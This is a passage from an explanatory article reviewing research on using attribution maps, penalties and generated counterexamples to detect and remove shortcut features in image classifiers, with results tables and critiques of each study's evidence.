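In these experiments, Ross and colleagues knew where the shortcut was, so the results support the penalty but don't show that a map could have found the shortcut. They also marked the regions where a trained network had its largest gradients, then trained a new network with a penalty on those regions. On the digits, one round of this restored ordinary accuracy, which is good evidence that the gradient maps had located the squares. After further rounds, some networks began to use the squares again, so someone still has to choose among the networks.

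The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is hard to choose if the validation data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest making the first two terms of the loss about equal. With a much larger λ₁, their network did no better than guessing. A network that ignores its input has a gradient of 0 everywhere, so its penalty is also 0.

A network can also satisfy the penalty and still rely on the shortcut. Suppose a tag's strength t is either 0 or 1 in every training picture, and the score climbs from 0 to 1 between t = 0.4 and t = 0.6. The slope is 0 at t = 0 and t = 1, so the penalty is 0, but removing the tag still takes the score from 1 to 0. The digit experiments show that this need not happen in practice, but Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, cite work in which researchers changed a network's maps almost at will without changing its predictions.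 They conclude that a penalty on maps does not guarantee that the network uses its input differently.

### Removing a shortcut that maps have found

Anders and colleagues instead used maps only to find shortcuts. They extended SpRAy to search ImageNet and found watermarks on pictures of cartons and garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, and a puzzle-piece pattern printed over pictures of jigsaws.

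They then tried two repairs. The first adds the shortcut to training pictures of every class and continues training, so that the shortcut no longer indicates a single class. The second adds a fixed step inside the network. They found a direction v, of length 1, that separates the network's internal states for pictures with the shortcut from those for pictures without it. The added step patches every state along v, taking the replacement value from the average state for pictures without the shortcut instead of from a second run. This repair resembles the one in which Marks and colleagues ablated learned features, and it works only if the network needs nothing else that lies along v.

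To test the first repair on 100 ImageNet classes, they pasted each shortcut onto every validation picture and compared the repaired network with a control that had the same extra training on unaltered pictures. The puzzle pattern ruined the control's accuracy, while the repaired network still got about 50% right. The repair also clearly helped with a watermark of Chinese characters from the carton pictures.

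The garbage truck watermark hardly affected either network, so there was little to repair. Yet the repaired network's maps consistently showed less relevance on the watermark than before, so anyone who judged by the maps would have counted this as a success too. Pasting the watermark onto other pictures would not detect a network that used it only in pictures that also contained a truck, so the researchers should also have erased the watermark from pictures of garbage trucks.

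Anders and colleagues also trained networks to ignore a direction in their internal activity that was meant to represent a shortcut. These networks did far better than the controls for all four shortcuts tried. But the test added the same direction used in training, so it shows only that the networks ignored that direction. The researchers went back to LRP maps to check whether the direction represented the shortcut. For one of the four, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, the maps suggested that the direction did not fully represent the shortcut.

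### When the map moves to the right place

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines how training that improves the look of attribution maps affects what a model relies on. The researchers used networks that classified 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients into three tumour types. They trained and tested the networks on five different splits of the patients, so that no patient's scans appeared in both the training and test sets of a split.

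One set of networks was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with an extra loss that compares Grad-CAM maps. This loss trains the network to make the map of a flipped or cropped scan match the original scan's map, flipped or cropped in the same way, more closely than it matches the maps of other scans. The loss doesn't use the outline of the tumour.

| Average over five splits | Ordinary training | With the extra loss |
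|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 |
| Strongest point of the map inside the tumour (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The scores in the last three rows measure whether the parts of an image that a map ranks highest affect the model's output. The insertion score tracks the probability of the class as pixels are restored to an uninformative picture, starting with the highest ranked. The deletion score tracks it as pixels are removed in the same order, and the third score removes whole regions. The maps moved towards the tumours, but one of these scores improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

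Akter and colleagues argue that consistency, position and faithfulness are separate properties, and that a gain in one is not evidence of a gain in another. When an image is flipped or cropped, a map can highlight a shortcut as consistently as it highlights a tumour. This is a concern for these scans because earlier research predicted the type of tumour from parts of the image outside it. For pituitary tumours, both kinds of network were more than 94% accurate, but the strongest point of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time.

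The argument is convincing, but the experiment adds only modest support. The overall insertion and deletion scores differed by 0.05 between the two kinds of network, while their standard deviation across the splits was 0.06 or 0.07, so the results are consistent with either a small gain or a small drop in faithfulness. The scores also depend on the networks themselves, since a network whose prediction changes more slowly as pixels are removed gets a worse deletion score even if its map is just as good. Covering the tumour and comparing how much each network's accuracy falls would test whether the extra loss term made the networks rely more on the tumour.

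### Retraining on generated counterexamples

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do not use attribution maps. They point out that maps can miss when a model relies on size, position or colour balance, and cannot highlight something absent. One of their datasets contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The number of cell layers defines the stage, but follicles at the later stage are usually also larger. A map that highlights the follicle would not show whether the network used the number of layers or the size.

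Their method has four steps:

1. An image generator changes a training picture as little as possible until the network gives a different answer.
2. A teacher decides whether the correct answer has changed too.
3. If it has not, the new picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged data.

For example, the generator may turn a blond woman into a blond man, and the network may then classify him as "not blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the training data then include a kind of picture they lacked. Each new picture is an input intervention, but nobody has to name the suspected feature beforehand.

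Bender and colleagues measured the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of the two classes with the presence or absence of the shortcut. It rose from 55.3% to 78.7% for the cancer images and from 65.9% to 83.9% for the follicles. Adding generated pictures that did not target the network's weaknesses changed neither figure. Improvement also depended on the teacher's knowledge. In a separate test with simple pictures of squares, a human teacher improved the network, while a teacher that decided at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

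Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others. Both had helped develop the method, so the comparison is not fully independent. Two of the other methods come from robustness research and use no explanations. One retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and the other gives more weight to groups with large errors. The third method is the projection from Anders and colleagues. The fourth is a penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, applied to the slope along the shortcut's internal direction.

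The researchers deliberately made the task hard. Except for the follicle dataset, each dataset had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation, and each rare combination appeared in only eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The table shows worst-group accuracy for six of the nine datasets, with the shortcut in brackets.

| Worst group (%) | Before repair | Last layer | Group weights | Projection | Internal penalty | Counterexamples |
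|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer (hospital), both classes skewed | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Cancer (hospital), one class skewed | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Follicle stage (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

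Retraining on counterexamples had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. On one version of the cancer images, it lowered accuracy on the worst group, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave it an advantage over the other methods. They had the correct group labels but had to learn from the few rare examples. Retraining the last layer normally uses fresh data, which the researchers did not provide.

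### What a successful repair shows about the map

If a repair guided by a map works, the marked region probably contained something that the network relied on. To confirm this, researchers should check that the same repair doesn't help when applied to a different region of equal size. Even then, the map may have missed other shortcuts, and its scores may not be proportional to how much the network relies on each region. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the map may have been wrong, the repair may have been too weak, or the network may have switched to another shortcut.

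Most of the successes in the table provide no evidence about maps, because the projection and the internal penalty used the true labels for the shortcut instead. Delzer and Bender repeated some of the repairs with labels obtained by sorting attribution maps with SpRAy. With these labels, the internal penalty raised average group accuracy on the smiling task from 51.3% to only 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with the true labels. For the follicles, it lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

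The labels were often poor. The researchers used SpRAy to pick out 30 non-smiling faces with a bold watermark, but only six of them had one. For hair colour, they got no usable labels, because the maps tended to group the pictures by background colour instead of gender. The background may have been a second, real shortcut, but there were no labels to test this. Chance also played a large part. For the squares, SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet the internal penalty reached 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. It is hard to pick the best repaired network with two validation pictures for each rare combination.

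In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues come closer to measuring what a map contributes. They trained networks to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, with hospital tags on half of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They computed SHAP maps and divided each image into seven regions according to where the positive scores clustered. They then gave GPT-4o a short description of each class, used it to label regions as irrelevant, and applied the penalty from Ross and colleagues to those regions.

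Accuracy on the worst group rose by an average of 16 points over seven runs, with no loss in average accuracy. Dividing the pictures by visible content instead of by the maps gave a gain of 11 points. GPT-4o's judgements were equally accurate in both cases, but the regions based on visible content often combined the tag with part of the knee. The maps therefore seem to have helped isolate the tag, although the results varied enough between runs (standard deviations of 6 and 4 points) to leave some doubt.

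The same method improved performance on the worst group in a collection of skin photographs, where coloured bandages were the shortcut. But GPT-4o marked regions outside the lesion as irrelevant even when they contained no bandage. An outline of the lesion might have worked just as well, so this improvement is weaker evidence that the maps had found the bandages.
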